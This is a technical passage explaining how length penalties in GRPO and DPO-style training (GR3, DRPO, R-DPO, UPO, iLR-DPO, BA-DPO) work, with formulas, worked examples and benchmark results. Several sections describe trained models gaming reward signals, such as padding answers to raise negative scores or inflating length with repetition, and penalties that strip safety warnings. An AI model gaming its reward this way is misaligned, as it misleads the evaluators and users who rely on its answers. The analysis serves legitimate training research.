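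R_truth can favour short answers even without a length term. It averages over claims, so an answer with one safe claim can score as well as one with twenty. Li, Wang and colleagues similarly criticise earlier methods for rewarding precision without recall and often making models too conservative.

### Limits and comparisons within a group

DAPO, an open-source reinforcement learning system, charges nothing for length until an answer approaches a limit. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give its length term, which the system multiplies by λ and adds to the reward, as

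$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le L_T - L_C \\[2pt] \dfrac{L_T - L_C - \ell}{L_C} & L_T - L_C < \ell \le L_T \\[4pt] -1 & \ell > L_T \end{cases}$$

With a limit L_T of 1,000 tokens and a transition zone L_C of 200, S is 0 up to 800 tokens, −0.5 at 900 and −1 from 1,000 onwards. S therefore doesn't reward the model for shortening a 700-token answer to a yes-or-no question. Nor does it reward cutting a 1,500-token answer to 1,200, because S is −1 for both.

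A single length limit lowers accuracy most on hard problems. Li, Lou and colleagues tested a simpler version on a small reasoning model, cutting answers off at a fixed length. With a cutoff of 4,000 tokens, the model scored 86.5% on MATH500, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO. On AIME 2024, where problems need much longer solutions, it scored 32.5%, compared with 41.0% for plain GRPO.

The Kimi k1.5 reward avoids a fixed limit by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. For a correct answer, the length term is

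$$S = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

and for a wrong answer it is the same number or zero, whichever is lower. The shortest correct answer can gain half a point and the longest can lose half a point. These amounts are the same whether the answers differ by 400 tokens or by four.

Wrong answers never get a bonus for brevity, but they can still be penalized for length. With λ = 1, four wrong answers of 100, 200, 300 and 500 tokens get rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.58 for each of the three shorter answers and −1.73 for the longest. Training then makes three wrong answers more likely because they are shorter than the fourth. Li, Lou and colleagues say that training collapsed when they tried this reward. They blame the length penalty being added whether or not the answer succeeds, but they omit the results, so their explanation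 is hard to judge.

### Charging only correct answers

A stricter gate charges correct answers and leaves wrong ones alone. One such reward, by Arora and Zanette, appears in both comparisons of methods. In the version that Li, Chen and colleagues use, it is

$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[R = 1]\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \bar{\ell}_c}{s_c}\right)$$

where ℓ̄_c and s_c are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct answers in the group. As long as λ is no more than 1, every correct answer scores above every wrong one, so a wrong answer can't win by being short.

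Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small length differences on easy prompts, where the answers tend to have similar lengths. If the mean is 100 tokens and the standard deviation is 2, four extra tokens raise the sigmoid from 0.5 to 0.88. If the standard deviation is 200, they raise it to only about 0.505. As expected, Li, Lou and colleagues found that a model trained with this kind of reward kept its accuracy on AIME 2024, but with λ = 0.2 its accuracy fell to 60.5% on the easier MATH500. Asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees around the origin, one such model wrote a single line of faulty algebra and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

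A further difficulty in preference training is that a reward model's scores don't divide answers into correct and wrong. A developer could penalize length only in answers that score above some threshold, but then a better answer can get a lower reward. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2, an answer that scores 0.49 keeps its full score, while one that scores 0.51 drops to 0.31. Li, Lou and colleagues tried several thresholds with a reward model. All of them produced lower rewards than plain GRPO and shorter answers than the starting model.

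Even with a reliable checker, a length penalty on correct answers can cause GRPO to discourage some of them. Li, Chen and colleagues give an example with six answers, three of which are correct and have lengths of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. Without a length term, each correct answer has an advantage of +1. With the penalty above and λ = 1, the correct answers receive rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong answers stay at 0. The group mean is about 0.26, so the longest correct answer has an advantage of about −0.2, and training makes it less likely.

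Their method, DRPO, keeps length out of the comparison between correct and wrong answers. It increases the mean log-probability per token of the correct answers, giving each one the weight

$$\omega(y) = \frac{e^{\,(1 - \ell/C)/T}}{\text{mean of } e^{\,(1 - \ell/C)/T} \text{ over the correct answers}}$$

and separately decreases that of the wrong answers, whatever their length. C is the maximum length, and a smaller T makes the preference for brevity stronger. With C = 8,000 and T = 0.1, the weights of the three correct answers are about 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15. With T = 0.5, they are about 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73. The longest answer gets much less encouragement, but its weight can't become negative. It may still lose probability overall, since making the shorter answers more likely leaves less for everything else.

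The formula for DRPO's weights comes from the same KL-regularized optimization problem that underlies DPO, with brevity as the reward and the model's own correct answers as the reference distribution. Li, Chen and colleagues tested DRPO on mathematics and logic puzzles. To use it for chat, a developer would first need a way to decide which answers count as correct.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

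Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR3, the method that Li, Lou and colleagues propose, needs no division into correct and wrong answers. It multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ̄ is the mean length of the answers in the group and α sets the strength of the penalty. The reward for an answer of average length is multiplied by 1/(1 + α), so a good answer loses more reward than a poor one of the same length.

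Suppose a good answer scores 1.0 at 400 tokens and a poor one scores 0.2 at 50. A linear penalty of 0.3 per 100 tokens ranks the poor answer higher, because the good answer gets 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the poor one gets 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. GR3 with α = 1 divides each score by one plus the ratio of the answer's length to the mean length, which is 225 tokens here. The good answer then ranks higher, with 1.0/(1 + 400/225) = 0.36 against 0.2/(1 + 50/225) = 0.16.

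The linear penalty in this example is very steep, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. At 0.2 per 100 tokens, the good answer would beat the poor one, 0.2 to 0.1. The poor answer also wins under GR3 once α goes above 6, because a very large α in effect ranks answers by reward per token. Multiplication protects completely only against answers with a reward of zero.

Li, Lou and colleagues prove that when rewards are only 0 or 1, GR3 is equivalent to penalizing length only in correct answers. The table shows the adjusted rewards for three correct answers and a wrong one. The linear penalty is 0.1 per 100 tokens, the other additive penalties have λ = 0.5, DAPO's limit is 800 tokens with a transition zone of 400, and GR3 has α = 0.33.

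| Form | Correct, 200 tokens | Correct, 400 tokens | Correct, 800 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length term | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Limit (DAPO) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Group range (Kimi k1.5) | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Correct answers only | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| GR3 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the reward by a length factor can still train a model to leave out content that matters. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to the answer about ibuprofen that includes the warning about ulcers, and 0.9 to a version half as long that omits it. With α = 0.33, GR3 lowers the complete answer's reward to 0.69 and the shorter one's to 0.74. GR3's length penalty takes the most reward from good answers, which are also the most likely to contain such a warning.

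### When scores are negative

Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. If answers of 400 and 50 tokens both score −1, the factors in the example above change their scores to −0.36 and −0.82. The longer answer now scores higher, so the model can raise a negative score by padding its answer.

Reward models often produce negative scores, but the sign is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every score would fit the preference data equally well. This shift makes no difference with an additive length penalty, but with a multiplicative one it turns RS into RS + 5S, and the extra 5S rewards brevity. A shift that counts as harmless shaping under the strict definition can therefore change the strength of a multiplicative penalty and even reverse its direction.

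GR3 avoids this in preference training by passing the scores through a sigmoid first:

$$R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here r is the raw score and y_ref is a reference answer to the same prompt. Any constant added to the raw scores cancels in the subtraction, and the sigmoid keeps the result between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the probability that a rater would prefer the answer to the reference. Li, Lou and colleagues introduce the sigmoid to make training more stable, but GR3 also needs it, or something like it, to discourage length. Applying the GR3 formula to raw scores could reward longer answers whenever the scores were negative.

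### How length enters the advantage

GRPO learns from how far each reward is from the group's mean, so an adjustment matters only through its effect on these differences. Li, Lou and colleagues work out that effect in two propositions, using μ for a mean within the group. For an additive term,

$$\hat{R} - \mu_{\hat{R}} = (R - \mu_R) + \lambda\,(S - \mu_S)$$

The length part has the same weight, λ, for every answer, however good or bad the answer is. For GR3,

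$$\hat{R} - \mu_{\hat{R}} = R\,(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R - \mu_R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, S)$$

Now each answer's own reward multiplies its length part, and the whole group shares one covariance. In both cases, dividing by the standard deviation of the adjusted rewards gives the advantage.

For the good and poor answers above, the parts are:

| Part | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty: reward | +0.40 | −0.40 |
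| Linear penalty: length | −0.53 | +0.53 |
| **Linear penalty: total** | **−0.13** | **+0.13** |
| GR3: length, weighted by own reward | −0.23 | +0.05 |
| GR3: reward | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| GR3: covariance | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| **GR3: total** | **+0.10** | **−0.10** |

Under the linear penalty, the poor answer gains as much reward for being short as the good answer loses for being long. Under GR3, the poor answer gains only a fifth as much.

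Li, Lou and colleagues conclude that GR3 exerts little pressure on length while rewards are low and more as they improve. This is true when a group contains both good and poor answers but, by their formula, not when all the answers are equally poor. If every answer in a group scores c, the adjusted differences are c(S − μ_S) and their standard deviation is c times that of S. The c cancels, so the advantages depend on length alone. Four answers that all score 0.1 get the same push towards brevity as four that all score 0.9. The push disappears only if c is exactly zero, which can happen when the reward comes from a checker but not when it comes from a sigmoid.

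The weight λ of an additive penalty cancels in the same way if all the rewards in a group are equal before the penalty is applied, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. When many groups contain near-ties, adjusting λ therefore gives a developer less control than it seems to.

GR3 doesn't escape the problem of negative advantages that DRPO was designed to solve. If all the answers in a group have the highest reward and their lengths differ, the longest must fall below the mean, however small α is. If a few answers are worse, a strong enough penalty can still push the longest good one below it. Li, Lou and colleagues therefore settle for protecting a typical good answer, one with the group's highest reward and average length. Its advantage stays at zero or above if

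$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1 + \alpha} \ge \mu_{\hat{R}}$$

During a short trial at the start of training, they measure how often this condition holds for different values of α, then choose the largest value for which it almost always holds, for example in 99.9% of cases. They discard groups in which every answer has the highest reward, because the condition fails in those groups unless all the answers are equally long.

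### GR3 in preference training

Li, Lou and colleagues tested GR3 on the versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They took prompts from Arena's preference data and scored the answers with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They then evaluated the models on Arena-Hard-Auto, in which an LLM judge compares answers in pairs with no correction for length, and on AlpacaEval, for which they report the length-controlled win rate.

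| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With GR3, the 8B model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its answers grew by only seven tokens on average. Plain GRPO doubled the length and scored slightly lower. If the judge favours long answers, as many do, the comparison was biased against GR3, which makes the result more convincing. Longer answers can't explain the 15.6-point gain, but other features that judges favour, such as formatting, could. The length-controlled gain on AlpacaEval was only 5.6 points.

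The value of α for chat was 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than the 0.33 used for mathematics and code. Surprisingly, this weak penalty still halved the length of the answers compared with plain GRPO. The sigmoid may be part of the explanation. If an answer of average length ties with the reference, its reward is 0.5. Doubling its length lowers the reward by about 0.0007, which an improvement of 0.003 points in the raw score would offset. If the answer instead beats the reference by seven points, its reward is 0.9991. Doubling its length then lowers the reward by 0.0013, and no improvement could offset that, because even a perfect score would add only 0.0009.

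So the same α can have a negligible effect early in training and a decisive one later, if the model's answers come to score far enough above the reference. This would fit Li, Lou and colleagues' observation that answers first grew longer and then became shorter. They attribute the pattern to GR3's design, which they say improves quality before reducing length. If the sigmoid is responsible, the result depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, and the same α could have a quite different effect with another reward model.

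### Is there really no trade-off?

Li, Lou and colleagues promise length control "without trade-offs" in their title and call the method lossless in the paper. Adding a length term can't raise the maximum of the KL objective that plain GRPO optimises, so GR3 can beat plain GRPO on that objective only if GRPO failed to reach the optimum. GR3 can also win on a benchmark because the reward model is wrong about which answers are better. Li, Lou and colleagues think long answers spread the learning signal over many tokens that contribute little, so the model learns more from shorter ones. That is plausible, but they support it mainly with sample answers rather than an experiment that isolates the effect.

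The paper's own results show that a stronger penalty can shorten answers at the expense of accuracy. On AIME 2024, raising α from 0.33 to 1 shortened a small reasoning model's answers from 8,381 tokens to 6,316 and lowered its accuracy from 45.2% to 34.9%. Even at 0.33, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 and 0.2 points lower than plain GRPO on the two coding benchmarks, though differences this small may be due to chance. The evidence supports the more modest claim that a carefully chosen α can remove much of the length that plain GRPO adds without a clear loss on these benchmarks.

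The chat benchmarks compare GR3 only with the starting model and plain GRPO, so they don't show whether GR3 beats a well-tuned linear penalty. In a separate comparison, additive penalties lowered the task reward during training at every strength tried, but the comparison didn't measure the quality of the finished models' answers. Both chat benchmarks rely on LLM judges, and both chat models belong to the same family.

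Li, Lou and colleagues also did not test whether the shorter chat answers were still accurate, kept the warnings a reader might need, or refused harmful requests as reliably as before. They advise developers to watch for answers that are too short in safety-critical uses, where people may need the full reasoning to check a conclusion.

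## Putting a length penalty into DPO

GR3 and the other adjustments modify a score that a reward model or a checker supplies during training. DPO has no such score, so Park and colleagues add the length penalty to the objective and repeat DPO's derivation. This gives the ordinary DPO loss with one extra term. Most papers call the method R-DPO, although the survey by Winata and colleagues lists it as LR-DPO.

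### The derivation

The starting point is the usual objective with a charge of α per token:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is the old objective with r − α|y| in place of r, so the old solution still applies after the same replacement:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

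Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The length term has changed sign because it moved to the other side of the equation. The next step is to put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Raters choose according to r, not r − α|y|, since the charge is the developer's and not theirs. Both answers carry the same β log Z(x), which cancels. With the model in training in place of π*, and s_θ for the implicit reward as before, the loss is

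$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

The last term is the *length margin*.

The same loss also follows if the developer doesn't mind long answers but raters overrate them by α per token, so that they choose according to q + α|y|, where q is quality. The margin then accounts for the raters' bias, and the implicit reward fits q alone. A developer can therefore use R-DPO either to penalize length or to correct for raters' bias toward it, but has to supply α in both cases.

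### Why the sign is right

The margin is positive when the preferred answer is the longer one, which looks like a reward for length. But the loss falls as the sum inside the logistic function rises, so a positive margin means the pair has already met part of its target before the model has learned anything. The model then learns less from it. In the gradient, each pair has the weight

$$\sigma\big(-\Delta - \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big), \qquad \Delta = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$$

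With α = 0.01 and a length difference of 50 tokens, the margin is 0.5 or −0.5. At the start of training Δ is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. R-DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.38 if the preferred answer is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the same sign in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They explain that, at convergence, the raters' choices fix the total inside the logistic function, so the more the length margin contributes, the less the implicit rewards have to contribute. Suppose raters pick an answer that is 50 tokens longer than its rival 62% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.5. The table shows what the model has to learn from such pairs if β is 0.1.

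| Loss | Gap in implicit reward | Odds of the longer answer, relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5 | × 148 |
| R-DPO | 0 | unchanged |
| R-DPO with a minus sign before the margin | 1.0 | × 22,000 |

With a minus sign before the margin, the optimal policy would be proportional to π_ref e^{(r + α|y|)/β}, so the model would get a bonus of α for every token. This mistake is easy to make because penalties usually have a minus sign. Anyone who copies the loss from a secondary source can check the sign on one pair, whose weight should fall when the preferred answer is longer.

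If raters are indifferent between the two answers, R-DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of the longer one by e^{−5}, or about 0.007. If all answers had equal rewards and the reference policy's answer lengths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 tokens, the mean at the optimum would be about 9 tokens. Real models trained with these settings don't get close to that, so training evidently stops well short of the optimum. The formula still shows that the strength of the penalty depends on α/β. With β = 0.5 and the same α, the factor for 50 extra tokens is 0.37.

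### The 2024 results

Park and colleagues tested the loss on Pythia 2.8B, whose answers plain DPO had made about twice as long. The R-DPO models still wrote slightly longer answers than the starting model, but they no longer produced many answers whose lengths were rare in the data. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the dataset. The penalty raised win rates a little on the Anthropic dialogues and lowered them a little on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 comparisons, a 90% confidence interval around a win rate near 50% extends about 5 percentage points each way, so the test could easily have missed a small loss of quality.

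In the main result, R-DPO models with a small β wrote about as much as models with a β of 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and close to 15% on TL;DR. Both differences were significant. They compare two ways of keeping answers short, so the 20% isn't what a developer would gain by adding the penalty and leaving β alone. A β of 0.5 limits length by holding the whole model close to the reference policy, which also prevents it from learning much else. The R-DPO models moved further from the reference policy and did better, so a length penalty seems to limit length with less loss of quality than a large β.

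On the dialogues with β = 0.1, plain DPO's win rate peaked early in training, while the R-DPO model kept improving for two passes through the data. Its final win rate was higher than plain DPO's, its answers were almost half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. This fits Park and colleagues' suggestion that a model goes on to learn subtler features when it can't raise its implicit reward through length.

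GPT-4's preferences don't guarantee that those features include accuracy. When asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck from U-Haul, the plain DPO model rambled about buying a driver's manual on Amazon and saving plastic packaging. The R-DPO model answered in two sentences that a driver needs a licence and at least 2.5 years of experience. GPT-4 preferred this to the dataset's answer, but the experience requirement looks made up.

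Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments will have trouble with the settings, because the paper gives different values of α in different places:

| Passage | Dialogues | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of answer lengths | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Win rates | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Course of training | 0.1 | – |
| Implicit reward and length | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.02 and 0.05 |

The larger α values probably have misplaced decimal points. If the lengths of the two answers in a pair were independent, the standard deviations in the data would imply a typical difference of about 104 tokens in the dialogues and 19 in TL;DR. An α of 0.01 for the dialogues and 0.05 for TL;DR would then give a typical margin of about 1. At 0.1 and 0.5, the typical margin would be about 10, and the model would learn almost nothing from pairs in which the longer answer won. The paper also reports β values of 0.5,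 0.1 and 0.05, but its passage on equal lengths mentions 0.01, which is probably meant to be 0.1.

A further test, on Microsoft's Phi-2 with UltraFeedback data, used an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.1. The penalty reduced the mean answer length only from 276 to 269 tokens, and the MT-Bench score went from 6.48 to 6.50. The reduction in length is surprisingly small, because UltraFeedback's answers are long and, at this α, a 100-token difference would give a margin of 5.

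### Margins from other rewards

A length margin charges the ulcer warning in the ibuprofen answer at the same rate as an offer of further help. MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization), which Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, can treat the two differently, because it takes its margin from any second reward. If R(x, y) is that reward, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - [R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)]\big)\big]$$

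Setting R = −α|y| gives R-DPO, but R could also penalize only repetition, or penalize length more when the prompt is a yes-or-no question. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a reward model to recognise verbosity and using it in place of length, since a long answer isn't necessarily verbose. But the verbosity model needs its own training data, and the raters could mistake length for verbosity.

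*Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) argues that margins of this kind have a basic weakness, because they can shrink a pair's weight in the gradient towards zero but can never make it negative. However strongly the second reward favours the rejected answer, training on that pair still raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. If the preferred answer were longer in every pair, R-DPO could slow the growth in length but couldn't reverse it.

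Most datasets contain some pairs in which the longer answer won and some in which the shorter one did, and the penalty can give the second group more total weight even when it is smaller. For example, if the answers in each of 100 pairs differ by 50 tokens and the longer one won 60 times, then with α = 0.01 those 60 pairs have a combined weight of about 23 at the start of training, and the other 40 have about 25. The overall push is towards shorter answers, although the raters favoured longer ones. The objection is therefore correct for a single pair but much weaker for a dataset as a whole.

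UPO, the method that Badrinath and colleagues propose, removes the weakness by taking the second reward out of the comparison. It adds a separate term to an ordinary preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[e^{\,A(x,y)/\tau}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

V(x) is a learned estimate of the reward that answers to the prompt typically get, η is the weight of the extra term, and a smaller τ makes the term favor high-reward answers more strongly. The average covers all the answers in the data, preferred or not. If R is −0.01 per token, V is −1 and τ is 1, a 50-token answer has a weight of 1.65 and a 150-token answer has a weight of 0.61. A model that fitted only this term, on equal numbers of 50-token and 150-token answers, would write 77 tokens on average instead of 100.

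UPO can therefore make a short answer more likely even though raters rejected it, which no margin can do within a single pair. It can also use unpaired answers. But the extra term only raises probabilities, and only for answers in the data, so it can't directly discourage a kind of long answer that the model has started to write but the data doesn't contain.

Badrinath and colleagues tested UPO on reading level and safety, not length. They trained five Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, using a reward that gave safety 95% of the weight. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data, considering helpfulness, safety and conciseness. UPO won 32.3% of the time and MODPO 22.1%, while the models before preference training won 29.4%. MODPO's answers had an average reading level of grade 8.7, the same as DPO's, and UPO's were at grade 7.5. MODPO's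 lack of improvement over DPO fits the objection to margins, because the preferred answer was the less readable one in 54% of the training pairs.

The comparison isn't quite a fair test of margins, though, because UPO used KTO, a preference loss that learns from single answers marked good or bad, while MODPO extended DPO. UPO's reading level was close to the starting models' grade 7.6, so much of its advantage may come from staying near those models. Some answers from the Pythia models were five to ten times as long with DPO as with UPO. UPO had no length reward, so imitating the answers in the data may have been enough to prevent rambling.

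### Penalising the model's current answers

R-DPO and UPO both learn from a fixed dataset, which contains few answers as long as those a DPO model eventually writes. Iterative length-regularised DPO (iLR-DPO) keeps R-DPO's loss but collects new pairs during training. In each round, the current model writes two answers to every prompt and a reward model picks the better one. The current model then trains on these pairs with a length margin and serves as the reference policy for that round. If the model starts writing very long answers, they appear in the next round's pairs, where the margin applies to them.

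Liu, Zhou and colleagues started from OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. In the first round they used existing answers and no penalty, because the best models on AlpacaEval 2 wrote about 2,000 characters and theirs still wrote less. From the second round on, α was 0.02. These are the results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
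|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| After round 1 (no penalty) | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| After round 3, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |
| After round 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |

Without a penalty, answers became almost three times as long as GPT-4's, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe some of them as meaningless repetition. The raw win rate would still have favoured that model by 7 points. (The paper's text gives its length-controlled win rate as 12%, apparently by confusion with the 12-point gap between its two win rates.)

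The penalised model also beat the unpenalised one on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. But a single round of DPO without a penalty scored higher still on Arena-Hard, at 22.1% compared with 20.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% after the second, when the penalty began. The penalty may have led the model to leave out steps it needed. But the second round was also the first in which the model learned from its own answers, and there are no GSM8K results for the unpenalised model to separate the two causes.

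The strength of the length penalty is harder to judge from α alone when DPO is repeated over several rounds. Each round uses the previous round's model as the reference for KL divergence, so the penalties add up. At the optimum, two rounds with the penalty would penalise the same extra tokens twice. The effects of the reward model's preferences also add up, including any bias towards longer answers.

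### Learning the size of the correction

In all of these methods the developer fixes the size of the penalty in advance. BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO), the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, learns it during training. In its simplest version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + b\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)\big]$$

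For length, δ is 1 for an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b (θ in the paper) is the raters' shared bias, and another version adds an adjustment for each rater. The loss has the same form as R-DPO's, with b in place of the per-token penalty. Training raises b when long answers win more often than the model currently predicts and lowers it when they win less often.

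The language model could instead learn the raters' preference for length as part of its implicit reward and leave b at zero. The identifiability theorem shows that these explanations can't be told apart from the raters' votes, so the outcome depends on whether b or the model adapts faster. Ferrara and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for b and rates between 0.0000005 and 0.000005 for the language models. The result didn't depend on whether b started at zero or at an estimate from the data. But with a higher learning rate, the language model adapted faster than b, so the learned value of b partly reflects the training setup.

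On MultiPref, b settled at about 0.8 for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.7 for a Llama model with 8 billion. At 0.8, a rater would choose the longer of two equally good answers 69% of the time. Counting every win of the longer answer as bias would have given 0.99. Ferrara and colleagues compared the resulting models with R-DPO and with SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. Each figure is an average of three runs:

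| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Accuracy gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Accuracy gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | +0.13 | 378 | +0.10 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | +0.02 | 344 | +0.03 |
| BA-DPO, with rater adjustments | 335 | 0.00 | 347 | +0.05 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | +0.09 | 383 | +0.06 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added, and R-DPO removed 77% of it in the small model and 89% in the large one. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, and clearly longer in the small model.

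Ferrara and colleagues tested whether each method corrected for length by the right amount, using each model's implicit reward to predict raters' choices on held-out pairs. The *accuracy gap* is the accuracy on pairs with a large length difference minus the accuracy on the other pairs. A model that has learned raters' preference for longer answers should predict best when the lengths differ greatly, so DPO's gap is positive. The researchers conclude from R-DPO's negative gap that it overcorrected and left the model preferring shorter answers.

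That conclusion is doubtful, because a model with no length bias should have a slightly negative gap if the raters are biased. Suppose one answer in each pair is a point better than the other, and raters also favour longer answers by a point. A model that judges only quality agrees with them 73% of the time when the lengths are similar. When the lengths differ, it agrees 69% of the time on average, 88% if the better answer is longer and 50% if it is shorter. The gap is −0.04, the same as R-DPO's.

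An experiment in the same paper supports this. Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset in which simulated raters favoured answers signed with certain names, then corrected a biased model until it used women's and men's names about equally often. The corrected model's gap was about −0.05, so R-DPO may have removed roughly the right amount, and BA-DPO too little. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names, but it may do worse on length because its yes-or-no attribute ignores length ratios below 1.5, so the model can still learn from those pairs that longer is better.

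A reward model scored the 8B models' answers almost exactly in order of length, with the reference policy at 4.9, R-DPO at 5.7, BA-DPO at 6.1, DPO at 6.5 and SamPO at 6.7. Those differences could reflect quality or the reward model's length bias. The comparison includes only one full set of R-DPO results, at α = 0.005. A smaller α might have given the same length as BA-DPO, so these results don't show that learning the coefficient works better than tuning it.

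Ferrara and colleagues took an α of 0.02 from earlier work, and with it the small R-DPO model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens. The model's use of Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% for DPO and 58% for the reference policy. This is an *off-target change*, one that a length penalty causes in a trait other than length.

### Choosing alpha

An α of 0.02 worked for iLR-DPO but ruined answers on MultiPref, so a value from one paper can't simply be reused on another dataset. At the start of training, the penalty's effect depends on α times the difference in length within a typical pair. An α that suits TL;DR, where summaries differ by perhaps 20 tokens, gives a margin ten times as large where answers differ by 200.

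A developer can get a first estimate of α by fitting a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the difference in length. Setting α to the slope treats the whole preference for longer answers as bias, while setting it to zero treats all of it as quality. If raters chose the longer answer with log-odds of 1 when it had 200 extra tokens, the range would run from 0 to 0.005. The developer can't narrow this range from the choices alone, but can do so by having raters compare answers with padded versions of them. If raters pick a version with 50 tokens of filler 55% of the time, the log-odds are 0.2, which suggests an α of 0.004.

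A constant penalty per token may also correct too much for large differences in length if it is right for small ones. Raters in MultiPref favoured the longer answer about as strongly when it was three times as long as when it was 1.5 times as long. However, R-DPO with α = 0.005 gives a margin of 0.5 for answers of 200 and 300 tokens, and a margin of 3 for answers of 300 and 900. Penalising the logarithm of length would help, because the margin would then depend on the ratio of the lengths. The margin for a threefold difference would be about 2.7 times the margin for a 1.5-fold one, instead of six times as in this example. The derivation still holds, because the penalty depends on one answer at a time.

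DPO lengthens answers far more than the labels justify, so even a good estimate of the raters' bias doesn't determine how long the trained model's answers will be. Developers have to train with several values of α while keeping β fixed, and compare the results. Liu, Zhou and colleagues in effect first chose a target length of about 2,000 characters and applied the penalty only once their model had reached it. A target like this is easy to check, but they took it from the models at the top of a leaderboard rather than from evidence about what readers need. MOPO would let the developer state such a target directly as a range.

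Average length also doesn't show whether proofs are complete, so the trial runs should include prompts that need long answers and check that those answers contain the necessary steps and warnings. If a value of α removes these steps and warnings before it removes padding, a smaller α will leave more of both, and the developer needs a second reward that distinguishes necessary content from padding.

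## Correcting the preference data or the reward model

Developers can also try to separate length from quality before training the policy, by changing the preference pairs or correcting the reward model's scores. If that works, the policy's objective needs no length term.

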